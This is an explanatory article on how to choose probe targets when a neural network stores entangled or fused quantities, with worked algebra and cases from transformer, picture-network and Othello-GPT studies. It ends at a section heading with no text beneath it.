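# Choosing probe targets for entangled or fused quantities in neural networks

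## What a probe predicts, and why the target matters

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity, called the target, from a neural network's internal activations while the network stays fixed. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network holds at a given point in its computation, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true.

A researcher can easily choose the wrong target for a probe, because a network doesn't necessarily store the variables a person would use to describe its task. It may instead store a difference or product of those variables. A probe for one of them can then score well even though the network doesn't store that variable separately.

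### Activations, probes and scores

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the input. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and later layers take the sum as input. In Meta's language model Llama-2-7B, this vector has 4,096 entries at every position.

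A linear probe predicts the target from a weighted sum of those entries. Write h for the activation, w for the list of weights and c for a constant. The prediction is

ŷ = w·h + c.

To fit the probe, the researcher runs the network on many inputs, records h and the true value y for each, and picks the w and c that minimise the sum of squared errors (y − ŷ)². This is ordinary least squares. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of squared weights, which keeps the weights small. For a yes-or-no target, the usual choice is logistic regression, which turns the same weighted sum into a probability.

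A probe must be scored on held-out data, meaning examples that weren't used to fit it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of named people, scaled to a variance of one. Their least-squares probe had a mean squared error of 0.05 on its training examples and 0.38 on held-out ones. For a ridge probe with a heavy penalty, the errors were 0.27 and 0.28. The least-squares probe had thousands of weights and not many more training examples than weights, so it fitted a lot of noise.

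Three scores are common:

- Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. It needs a baseline, since a probe that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time if 90% of the answers are "no".
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.
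- R², for numerical targets, is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the mean. A perfect probe has an R² of 1. On held-out data R² can be negative, when the probe does worse than the mean.

A nonlinear probe has at least one intermediate step between the activation h and the prediction. The usual kind is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which computes several hundred weighted sums of h, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each, and takes a weighted sum of the results. An MLP has many more parameters than a linear probe. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) compares the two on the same 4,096-number activation. The linear probe has 4,097 parameters, and the MLP, with 256 hidden units, has 1,049,089.

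### Why a more powerful probe is weaker evidence

A probe learns from labelled examples, so with enough capacity it can learn to compute the target from other information in the activation. Suppose that a network stores two independent factors a and b, each with mean zero, along separate directions, and never multiplies them. The best linear probe for the product ab then has an R² of zero, because ab is uncorrelated with both a and b. An MLP with enough hidden units and data will predict ab almost perfectly, but it does the multiplication itself, so its score can't be used to tell whether the network ever computed the product. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to a camera, which hasn't learned image classification just because a classifier trained on its pictures works.

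Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's score the probe could have produced by itself. Their main case was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags, on activations from ELMo, an early language model that produces a vector for each word in context. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. Because the tags are random, no network can have learned them in advance, but a probe can still learn them by identifying each word from its activations and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

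| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gains a tenth of a point on the real task and more than twenty points on the random one, so most of its extra capacity evidently goes into memorising. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe tags slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang therefore suggested that the first layer's advantage may come from easier access to the identity of the word rather than from a better representation of parts of speech.

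Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued against restricting probes to simple ones. In their view, probing should estimate the mutual information between activation and target, which is the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the target. Any probe's performance gives a lower bound on that amount, so one should always take the best-performing probe, however complex. The argument is correct on its own terms but, as they acknowledged, has an awkward consequence. The activations for a sentence can contain no more information about its grammar than the sentence does, so if information is all that matters, there is no need to examine the network. They concluded that the field needs a better definition of "ease of extraction", which is roughly what a restriction to simple probes tries to capture. As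 criteria for choosing a probe, however, control tasks and the rival "control functions" of Pimentel and colleagues are similar. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) showed that the two have the same error, up to irrelevant terms, and that in experiments they mostly pick the same probes.

Control tasks are still used, and they do catch false positives. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, trained an MLP probe on Llama-3.1-8B to name the typical colour of an object. The right answer was among the probe's top ten guesses 82% of the time, but the control probe reached 88%. There are few colour words, so a probe that has learned only which ones are common will do well at either task.

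Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for two properties of sentence structure, because the control labels depend only on the word, and word identity is easier to decode from the residual stream than syntax is. The control also has to match the shortcut the probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could exploit a state's position in the chain of reasoning, so the control labels vary by position, not by word.

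A control task tests whether the probe could have learned arbitrary labels, but it does not compare the chosen target with another target the network might be storing instead.

### Three situations under one name

Researchers often say that two factors are "entangled" in a network. The word covers three situations that call for different responses.

When a probe's target is correlated with another attribute in the dataset (a nuisance attribute), the probe may detect that attribute instead. If most of the positive sentences are about science, for example, a probe for positive sentiment can score well by detecting science, even if the network represents sentiment and subject completely separately. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known sentiment, subject domain, voice and tense, and raised the correlation between pairs of these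 by repeating some examples. Linear probes tracked the true labels about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 and got worse beyond it. At a correlation of 1, no method can separate the factors without further assumptions. The remedy is better data, in which the target and the nuisance attribute vary separately.

**The network stores the factors along overlapping directions.** Suppose the activation is h = a·u + b·v, where u and v are unit vectors separated by an angle θ. Reading along u gives a + b cos θ, which mixes the two factors unless u and v are at right angles. The weights w = (u − v cos θ)/sin²θ cancel b and recover a exactly, but sensitivity to noise grows as 1/sin θ, which is nearly sixfold at 10 degrees. In this case a is a suitable target, and the probe has to find the direction of w.

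**The network stores a fused quantity in place of the factors.** It computes a − b or ab and keeps only the result. Neither a different direction nor a more powerful probe can recover a, because many pairs of values for a and b give the same activation, so the probe's target has to change. "Fused" is not a settled technical term; papers also use "joint", "composite" or "conjunctive", and these words do not always mean the same thing.

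These situations can occur together, and a single probe score does not distinguish them. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location in the model, the definition of the feature and the evaluation dataset. In the simplest fused case, the feature definition and the evaluation dataset determine the outcome.

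### A worked example: storing only a difference

Let a and b be independent, with mean zero and standard deviations 1 and s. The network stores only the difference d = a − b. A researcher who does not know this trains a linear probe for a.

The probe has a single weight: â = w·d. Its mean squared error is

E[(a − w(a − b))²] = E[((1 − w)a + wb)²] = (1 − w)² + w²s²,

where the cross term drops out because a and b are independent. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = 1/(1 + s²). Putting this back into the error gives s²/(1 + s²), and since a has variance 1,

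R² = 1 − s²/(1 + s²) = 1/(1 + s²).

If b varies little, say s = 0.2, then the probe for a has R² = 1/1.04, or about 0.96, and the probe for b has R² = s²/(1 + s²), or about 0.04. The difference comes from the dataset, because the network treats the two factors alike apart from the sign. Most researchers would nevertheless report from these scores that the network represents a, and would probably add that it does not represent b.

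None of the previous section's tools reveals a problem. The probe is as simple as possible. If the researcher shuffles the values of a among the inputs as a control, the R² falls to about zero, so selectivity is about 0.96. High selectivity does not indicate here that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes it to. An MLP would not help either if a and b follow normal distributions, because the best possible prediction of a from d is then linear.

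Changing the data exposes the problem. The probe fitted at s = 0.2 has a weight of about 0.96. Applied without refitting to data where s = 1, it has an error of (1 − 0.96)² + 0.96² × 1, or about 0.93 with the unrounded weight, and R² drops to about 0.07.

| s in the test data | Probe for a, fitted at s = 0.2 | Probe for a, refitted | Probe for d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 1 |
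| 2 | −2.70 | 0.20 | 1 |

The probe for d is exact on every row, while the score of the probe for a depends on how much b varies. We would expect this pattern if the network stores only the difference, a − b. The exact probe for d is not enough evidence on its own, because a network that stored a and b separately would also allow an exact linear readout of a − b, with weights of 1 and −1. But that network would also allow an exact readout of a, however much b varied.

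Two inputs show this more directly. When a = 1 and b = 0.1, the network stores d = 0.9 and the probe's readout for a is 0.87. If b rises to 1.1 while a stays at 1, the stored value falls to −0.1 and the readout falls to −0.10. In general, with a fixed, a change of δ in b moves the readout by −0.96δ. At s = 0.2 a change of 1 in b is five standard deviations, so the original test data would almost never contain one.

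Whether a probe passes an intervention test can depend on which factor the researcher changes. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, separates "weak decodability", a good score on data like the training data, from "strong decodability", where the same probe must stay accurate after deliberate changes to the input factors the target depends on. Here the target is a, and the probe passes the stricter test if only a changes, since raising a by 1 raises the readout by 0.96. The failure appears only when b changes and a does not, and a researcher must already suspect that b is involved to run that check.

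Which variable a network stores and which it uses are separate questions. In the example, the network stores d, and a probe can reveal this if the researcher thinks to try d as a target and varies a and b independently. A later layer might act on d, act only on its sign, or ignore it, and no probe score distinguishes these cases. Emneby and colleagues found a clear instance of this problem in a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. Their least-squares probe predicted the probabilities of those states with a tenth of the held-out error of a ridge probe. However, shifting the activation along the least-squares probe's directions left the network's output almost unchanged, while shifting it along the ridge probe's directions mostly moved the output as it should.

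## Joint and separate encoding of several factors

In the worked example, the network discards a and b and keeps only their difference. A network can also keep full information about several factors, either in a separate record for each factor or in a single record that covers every combination of their values. A probe for any one factor can score perfectly in both cases.

### Counting dimensions

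Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, analyze both joint and separate encoding in networks that predict sequences. Their basic data source is a hidden Markov model, a process with a state that the observer never sees. At each step the process emits a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state. To predict the next token as well as possible, a network needs to represent the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. With d states, these d probabilities sum to 1, so they vary in d − 1 dimensions.

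Suppose that the hidden state consists of two factors with three possible values each. Let pᵢ be the probability that the first factor has value i, qⱼ the probability that the second has value j, and Jᵢⱼ the probability of both together. A joint representation stores J. It has nine entries and varies in 8 dimensions. A factored representation stores p and q in separate subspaces, ideally at right angles, and needs 2 + 2 = 4 dimensions. For N factors with d₁, …, d_N states, the counts are

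joint: (d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N) − 1,

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1).

| Hidden factors | Joint | Factored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with 2 states | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Two with 3 states | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Five with 3 states | 242 | 10 | 232 |

The factored representation is smaller because it leaves out correlations between the factors. Suppose each factor has three equally likely values. If the factors are independent, every Jᵢⱼ is 1/9. If they always match, J₁₁, J₂₂ and J₃₃ are 1/3 and the other six entries are zero. The lists p and q are the same in both cases, so a network that stores only p and q has to make the same prediction for both.

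### When factoring loses nothing

If Jᵢⱼ = pᵢqⱼ in every context, p and q determine J and the smaller representation is lossless. Shai and colleagues show that this holds for a class of processes they call conditionally independent. For a given token x, let A(i, i′) be the probability that the first factor moves from i to i′ and makes its contribution to x, and let B(j, j′) be the same for the second factor. The process is conditionally independent if the probability of the combined move is always the product A(i, i′)B(j, j′). After the network sees x, the updated joint probability of i′ and j′ is then proportional to

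Σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ A(i, i′) B(j, j′).

If Jᵢⱼ = pᵢqⱼ before the update, the double sum factors into (Σᵢ pᵢ A(i, i′)) × (Σⱼ qⱼ B(j, j′)), which is again a product. If J starts as a product, it therefore stays one, and a network can update p and q separately without computing J.

The condition is weaker than independence because it allows the second factor's behaviour to depend on what the first has just emitted. This is allowed because the token reveals that output. Two such factors can be correlated across the dataset, but once the tokens are known, the state of one gives no further information about the other.

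### Why a good score on each factor fits both geometries

To get a factor's distribution from the joint one, add up the entries for the other factor's values:

pᵢ = Jᵢ₁ + Jᵢ₂ + Jᵢ₃.

This is a weighted sum with weights of 1 and 0, which a linear probe can compute. The probe for p therefore has an R² of 1 on both a joint representation and a factored one, where p is stored directly. A researcher who successfully probes for every factor has learned that the information is present, but the scores are no evidence that the network represents the factors separately.

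The reverse does not work. The joint probabilities are products, pᵢqⱼ, and a linear probe on a factored representation can't multiply. This makes the joint distribution the more informative target, although its raw entries are a poor choice. Suppose p and q (dropping the subscripts) vary independently from context to context, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

pq = μ² + μ(p − μ) + μ(q − μ) + (p − μ)(q − μ).

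A linear probe on the factored representation captures everything except the last term, which is uncorrelated with both p and q. The probe's R² is therefore 2μ²/(2μ² + σ²). With μ = 1/3 and σ = 0.2, R² is 0.85, which could be mistaken for decent evidence of a joint representation even though p and q are encoded separately.

A better target is the last term, the centred product (p − μ)(q − μ). Under the same assumptions, its linear R² is 0 on a factored representation and 1 on a joint one. Centred products also account for the extra dimensions in the table. Two three-state factors have 2 × 2 = 4 independent centred products, which matches the difference between the joint representation's 8 dimensions and the factored representation's 4. The probe must be linear, because an MLP could compute the product from a factored representation.

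### What transformers learned from five hidden factors

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from five processes running in parallel. Three were three-state hidden Markov models that each emitted one of three symbols. The other two each emitted one of four symbols and were more general three-dimensional processes that no finite hidden Markov model can reproduce. Each combination of the five symbols had its own token, numbered from 0 to 431, so the network could not tell from a token's number that it stood for five symbols.

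Linear regression on the residual stream recovered the predictive state of all five processes accurately. They point out that this result is consistent with both a factored and a joint representation, so they counted dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. Before training, it took about 100 directions to cover 95% of the variance. The number fell below 10 early in training and then settled at 11. A factored representation should need 10. A joint representation has 242 dimensions, but many of them vary very little, so it should need about 135 at the same threshold.

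The main network's residual stream had 120 entries, too few for the joint representation, so a low count could just reflect a lack of room. However, networks with 480 entries gave similar results, and so did training on longer sequences.

To find out where each factor is stored, they used a procedure called vary-one analysis:

1. Fix the symbol sequences of four factors and generate many sequences for the fifth.
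2. Record the activations and subtract their mean, which removes the contribution of the four fixed factors.
3. Repeat this for many settings of the fixed factors and pool the results.
4. Run principal component analysis on the pool. The leading directions are the subspace of the factor that varied.

This procedure is informative about geometry because, unlike a probe, it picks up everything that changes with the factor, including changes that don't help predict it. In a joint representation, changing p changes J by the change in p times q, so the direction of the change in J depends on the other factor's state. Pooled over many settings, the changes from one factor would span up to 2 × 3 = 6 dimensions if there are two factors, and up to 162 if there are five. In a factored representation, they span 2.

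The dimensions of the five factors' subspaces summed to 14 (again at 95% of variance), and the pooled data for all five had 12. Shai and colleagues read the small gap as a sign that the subspaces are nearly at right angles. The gap shows that the factors share few directions, but it doesn't show the angles between them, since even two lines 10 degrees apart span two dimensions.

The second measure, subspace overlap, is the average squared cosine of the principal angles between two subspaces, which are the angles between their best-aligned directions. It is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. Over training, the overlap fell sharply for all ten pairs of factors, but only for the first two directions of each, the two that the theory predicts.

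Vary-one analysis requires control over the data-generating process. It also works only if one factor can change while the others stay fixed, which rules out the chain, where each factor depends on the ones before it. For such processes, Shai and colleagues suggest using the space spanned by a probe's weights for each factor. On data from a five-factor chain, 95% of the variance again fell within 10 dimensions.

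### What happens when factoring costs accuracy

In further runs, Shai and colleagues replaced each token with a random one with probability ε. This breaks the factors' conditional independence, because a genuine token carries information about all five factors, a random one carries none, and the input doesn't mark which tokens are random. If the evidence about one factor suggests that a token is genuine, the token's evidence about the other four becomes more reliable. The best predictions then depend on correlations between the factors, which a factored representation omits.

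At every noise level, the networks still first compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, then later expanded them. At ε = 0.05 or below, the final representation was close to the factored one. At higher noise levels it used more dimensions, but even at ε = 0.5 the spread of variance looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, a tendency that comes from the architecture and training method rather than the data. A less interesting explanation is that separate information about each factor reduces the prediction error most at first, and correlations matter only for the error that remains. Both explanations fit the order of events. Either way, the right target for a probe could change during training, since a centred product that is absent from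 an early checkpoint may be present in a later one.

Recurrent networks, which carry a single state forward from token to token, gave less clear results. A plain recurrent network of width 32 matched the transformers, with about 10 dimensions, but one of width 64 needed about 16. LSTMs, a more elaborate type, showed a similar spread even at width 32. All of these networks were far from the joint prediction.

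It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. The transformers had at most four layers, and the data came from processes that consist of five parts. Each factor's hidden state also corresponded one-to-one to the probabilities of its next symbol, so the experiments can't show whether the transformers encoded the hidden states or the next-symbol probabilities. The output layer might also favour factoring by itself. In the noise-free case with independent factors, a token's probability is the product of five symbol probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. A transformer's output scores are log probabilities up to a constant, so it can compute them by adding five separate contributions. Shai and colleagues consider it plausible that larger models factor too, but they did not test one.

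### The case for fractured representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, present evidence in the other direction. Their "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis holds that standard training tends to split a single concept into pieces, which different parts of the network compute separately for different inputs. The pieces also interfere with unrelated functions, so changing one affects the others. "Entangled" is used more broadly here than when it refers to overlapping readouts. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which computes each regularity once, reuses it, and keeps independent functions apart.

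The evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture, taking a pixel's position and its distance from the centre as input and giving the pixel's colour as output. Kumar and colleagues took several such networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks behind them. One of these networks draws a skull. They then trained a second network, with the same layers but random initial weights, to draw the same skull by gradient descent. The two pictures are practically identical.

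They first displayed neurons' activations as images, which show a neuron's entire behaviour because it has one activation per pixel. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists. In the trained one, the images are an irregular patchwork through all 12 layers before the output, and only the final picture is symmetrical. They also changed one weight at a time and redrew the skull. In the evolved network, changing some weights opens the mouth or closes an eye and leaves the rest of the face intact. In the trained network, such changes distort the picture and break its symmetry.

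One objection is that individual neurons are an arbitrary choice of axes, and that the trained network might look orderly along other directions in its activations. Kumar and colleagues responded by plotting principal components instead of neurons and by changing the weights along random directions. The trained network still looked disordered. This only partly answers the objection, because the comparison rests on visual judgement of a few pictures. They also selected the weight changes shown in the paper, although they published the complete set.

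Kumar and colleagues' evidence for language models is behavioural. GPT-3, for example, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three trials out of three, but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. Separate procedures for adding different things would produce this pattern, but one can't tell from the wrong answers how the network computed them. GPT-4 no longer made the error. They note that it may have acquired a unified procedure or may just have covered more cases.

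Later work replaced some of the visual judgement with measurements. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) built networks by hand that compute the absolute value as |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and trained others on the same function from scratch. They then repeatedly trained both kinds to lower the slope from 1 to 0.25 and raise it again, using only inputs of zero or above. The hand-built networks preserved the original function much better on negative inputs, but only when the slope changed in small steps. The advantage disappeared when the new target was a sawtooth wave, which doesn't fit the symmetry. The evolved picture networks also forgot less than trained ones. These experiments measured forgetting, so they support the claim about structure indirectly.

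*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find compositional solutions as well as fractured ones in this type of picture network, within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues obtained more regular activations by training the picture network together with a second network that compresses them, and penalising activations that compress badly. They acknowledge that the mechanism that makes a representation fractured or unified is still not understood.

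These findings conflict with those of Shai and colleagues less than the titles suggest. Their transformers were trained on many sequences in which five factors varied. A network trained on one skull gets no examples of the mouth opening while the rest of the face stays still, so it has no independent variation to learn from. The two groups also measured different things. Shai and colleagues examined where information lies in the activations, while Kumar and colleagues examined how a network computes its output. A network could compute a factor with many special-purpose rules and still write the result to a single clean subspace.

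Fracture would matter most for probing if the pieces write their results in different places. A probe for a running total, trained only on sentences about stationery, might then find the direction that encodes the total in those sentences and fail on sentences about poultry. The probe would have the right target, but its training data would cover only one piece.

### XOR: the smallest joint representation

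Two yes-or-no features are the simplest case in the table. Their joint representation has 3 dimensions, and their factored representation has 2. The extra dimension corresponds to their exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of them is true.

Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1 and the network stores each along its own direction. A linear probe can then read "a and b" by checking whether a + b exceeds 1.5, and "a or b" by checking whether it exceeds 0.5, even if the network stores nothing more. This depends on the stored values clustering around 0 and 1. If a feature is a graded quantity with a cut-off in the middle, a straight boundary may fail even for "and".

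XOR can't be read this way, as four inequalities show. A probe with weights w_a and w_b and threshold t would need

w_a > t, w_b > t, 0 ≤ t, and w_a + w_b ≤ t.

Adding the first two inequalities gives w_a + w_b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t ≥ t, which contradicts the last inequality. A linear probe can therefore decode XOR only if the activation contains something that is not a weighted sum of a and b. The product ab is enough, because a XOR b = a + b − 2ab. XOR is thus the two-feature version of the centred product, and if a linear probe can decode it, the activations contain some combination of the two features.

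Llama-2-13B contains such combinations even where they have no apparent use. In the main experiment, the inputs were statements about the locations of cities, such as that Chicago is in Madagascar, and their negations. Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Linear probes on the layer 14 residual stream, over the final full stop, read the XOR of "the speaker is Alice" and "the statement contains a negation" (whether exactly one of them is true) with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. The XOR remained readable after the activations for negated and plain statements were each shifted to a mean of zero, which makes negation itself unreadable.

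The effect varies in strength. In an informal check on a different model, probes reached over 90% accuracy on each of two features, speaker and the sentiment of product reviews, but at most 75% on their XOR. It would be odd if the effect were fully general, because XORs are features too, so a model with N basic features would also store XORs of XORs, about 2ᴺ features in all.

Researchers disagree about why these XORs are there, and one view is that they are incidental. Attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, may process both features. If a head contributes a little less to a when b is present, the direction that represents a shifts slightly with b. The activation then contains a(u + bδ), where u is the usual direction for a and δ is the shift, and this includes the product ab. A probe could also add up weak signals from many other features correlated with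 "a and b". The XORs are less likely to be a chance result of having thousands of dimensions, because a copy of the model with shuffled weights did not show the same effect.

The other view is that the model computes XORs because they are useful, as some clearly are. For example, a negation reverses whether a statement is true, and in Othello, whether a disc belongs to the player about to move is an XOR of the disc's colour and the colour whose turn it is. A model might also compute many combinations in its early layers, before it is clear which ones later layers will use.

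Each explanation may be right for some XORs. In the city data, negation and speaker lined up with the first and third principal components, and their XOR became visible only from the sixth component onwards. The incidental account predicts such a small share of the variance, but a minor, useful feature could also have one, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Training a probe where one feature never changes

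Stored XORs can harm a probe whose target has nothing to do with them. Let a be the target and b some other feature, now written as +1 for yes and −1 for no. In this notation the XOR of a and b is just −ab. Suppose the network stores

h = a·u + b·v + g·ab·w,

where u, v and w are unit vectors at right angles and g is the strength of the XOR relative to the other two features.

If b is −1 throughout the training data, the activations are a(u − g·w) − v. The direction that separates yes from no best is then u − g·w, since a and the XOR are the same label in these data. When the researcher applies the probe to inputs with b = +1, the readout changes:

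- with b = −1, it is a(1 + g²);
- with b = +1, it is a(1 − g²).

If the XOR is weak, say g = 0.3, the readout drops from 1.09a to 0.91a. The probe still works but tolerates slightly less noise. If the XOR is as strong as the features themselves (g = 1), the readout is zero and the probe performs at chance. For g above 1, it gives the wrong answer.

Holding b constant makes a and ab perfectly correlated. The usual advice, to make sure that no other feature is correlated with the target, doesn't prevent this, because a constant b is not correlated with anything. More generally, if a is balanced and independent of b, the correlation between a and ab equals the mean of b. In a dataset where b is −1 in 90% of examples, that correlation is −0.8. If b is balanced as well, the correlation is zero and the best linear probe uses u alone.

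No dataset can balance every feature a language model represents, but probes often work on data unlike their training set, which suggests that most XORs are weak. In Llama-2-13B, for example, a truth probe trained only on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but one trained on affirmative statements transferred less well to negated ones. When data is limited, it makes sense to start by varying the features most likely to interact with the target. For truth, that means varying negation before the speaker's name.

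## Othello: disc colour or disc owner

The best-known case of a new probe target changing the conclusion about a network comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) probed a transformer for the colour of the disc on each square and concluded that it represents the board nonlinearly. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda (2023) probed the same transformer for the owner of each disc (whether it belongs to the player about to move) and found a linear representation. Colour is the XOR of owner and turn, and a linear probe can't compute the XOR of two features.

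### The game and the network

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs several squares away, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

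Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an 8-layer transformer with a residual stream of 512 entries, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The input is the list of moves so far, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares. Nothing in it indicates that the squares form a board or that there are two players. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when they removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of the game tree, from the training data.

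### Probing for black, white or empty

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Most people would describe a board this way, and a short program can compute the correct labels from the list of moves. The researchers' nonlinear probe was an MLP with one hidden layer.

| Error rate at the best layer | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | 20.4% | 1.7% |
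| Untrained network | 26.7% | 25.4% |

The linear probe's error rate is close to that of a probe that can detect only whether a square is empty. Outside the centre, a square is empty if no one has played there, which is a linear function of the input. Over a 60-move game, an average of about 30 of the 64 squares (47%) are empty. A probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of each disc at random is therefore wrong on half of the other 53%, or 26.5% of all squares. That is almost exactly the linear probe's error rate on the untrained network, and its rate on Othello-GPT is only about 6 points lower.

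Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the information that the nonlinear probe found. They picked a square and used gradient descent to adjust the activation at the latest move until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state. They repeated this at every later layer, because those layers would otherwise restore information about the original board. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's top N predictions and counted the false positives and false negatives. The average number of errors was 2.68 without the intervention and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

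They concluded that the network uses a representation of the board and that this representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

### From colour to owner

Nanda considered two explanations. The network might store the board nonlinearly, or it might store simpler variables linearly and the probe might compute colour from them. He thought the second more likely, but the successful interventions seemed to support the first.

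He found the answer by studying one neuron. He took two games that differed only in the last move, which made square C0 legal in one and illegal in the other (he used letters for the rows and numbered the columns from zero), and copied activations from one run to the other. Patching neuron 1393 in layer 5 was enough to recover 75% of the difference in the network's score for C0. He then looked at the positions where this neuron was most active:

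- with black to move, D1 was white and E2 was black;
- with white to move, D1 was black and E2 was white.

These patterns have opposite colours but the same ownership. In both, the opponent has D1 and the player to move has E2. Since C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal, this makes C0 a legal move if it is empty.

Nanda next trained two linear probes to classify squares as black, white or empty, one on positions with black to move and the other on positions with white to move. Both were almost perfectly accurate. The black-to-move probe also worked fairly well on white's turns once he swapped "black" and "white" in its output, though it did less well in the corners. If the probe had found colour, it would have transferred without the swap. The black-versus-white directions in the two probes were nearly negatives of each other.

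Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained a linear probe on all moves together, with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". Its accuracy at the best layer was 99.6%, compared with 98.7% for a nonlinear colour probe and 75.0% for a linear colour probe. Changing the target from colour to owner made the linear probe slightly more accurate than the nonlinear colour probe. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own network and got almost the same result, with linear accuracy of up to 99.5% for owner and about 75% for colour at every layer.

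Interventions also became simpler. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for the new owner to the residual stream. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.723 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for gradient descent through the nonlinear probe. They had to add the direction at several layers for the intervention to work.

### The algebra

Let c be a disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, and let t be the player to move, coded the same way. The owner is

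m = c·t,

which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Since t² = 1, multiplying both sides by t gives c = m·t.

| Disc | Player to move | c | t | m = c·t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 (mine) |
| Black | White | +1 | −1 | −1 (yours) |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 (yours) |
| White | White | −1 | −1 | +1 (mine) |

Suppose the network stores m and t linearly, each along its own direction. A linear probe for colour can then use only a weighted sum of the two. The average of c·m equals the average of t, which is zero if each player is to move in half of the positions. The average of c·t equals the average of m, which is zero if each player owns half of the discs. If both conditions hold, colour is uncorrelated with m and t, so the best weights are zero.

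The second condition doesn't quite hold in real games. The player who just moved has also flipped some discs, so that player tends to own slightly more than half of the discs on the board. Knowing whose turn it is therefore gives a weak clue to a disc's colour, which may help explain why linear colour probes do slightly better than chance.

A nonlinear probe needs very little capacity to compute colour from m and t, because

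c = |m + t| − 1.

When m and t match, this gives 2 − 1 = 1, and when they differ, it gives 0 − 1 = −1. If an empty square has m = 0, the formula gives 0. An MLP can compute the absolute value with two hidden units.

If t is held fixed, the product reduces to c = m with black to move and c = −m with white to move. This is why Nanda's probes for alternate moves both worked but had opposite directions. A researcher who collected only positions with black to move would therefore have found an excellent linear probe for colour and had no reason to doubt it, but on white's turns the same probe would have given the wrong colour for almost every disc.

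The formula depends on whose turn it is. The move number usually indicates this, since black plays the odd moves and white the even ones, but a player with no legal move has to pass, which breaks the alternation. Nanda left out games with passes. Anyone who includes them needs to compute the labels from whose turn it actually is.

### What the nonlinear probe showed

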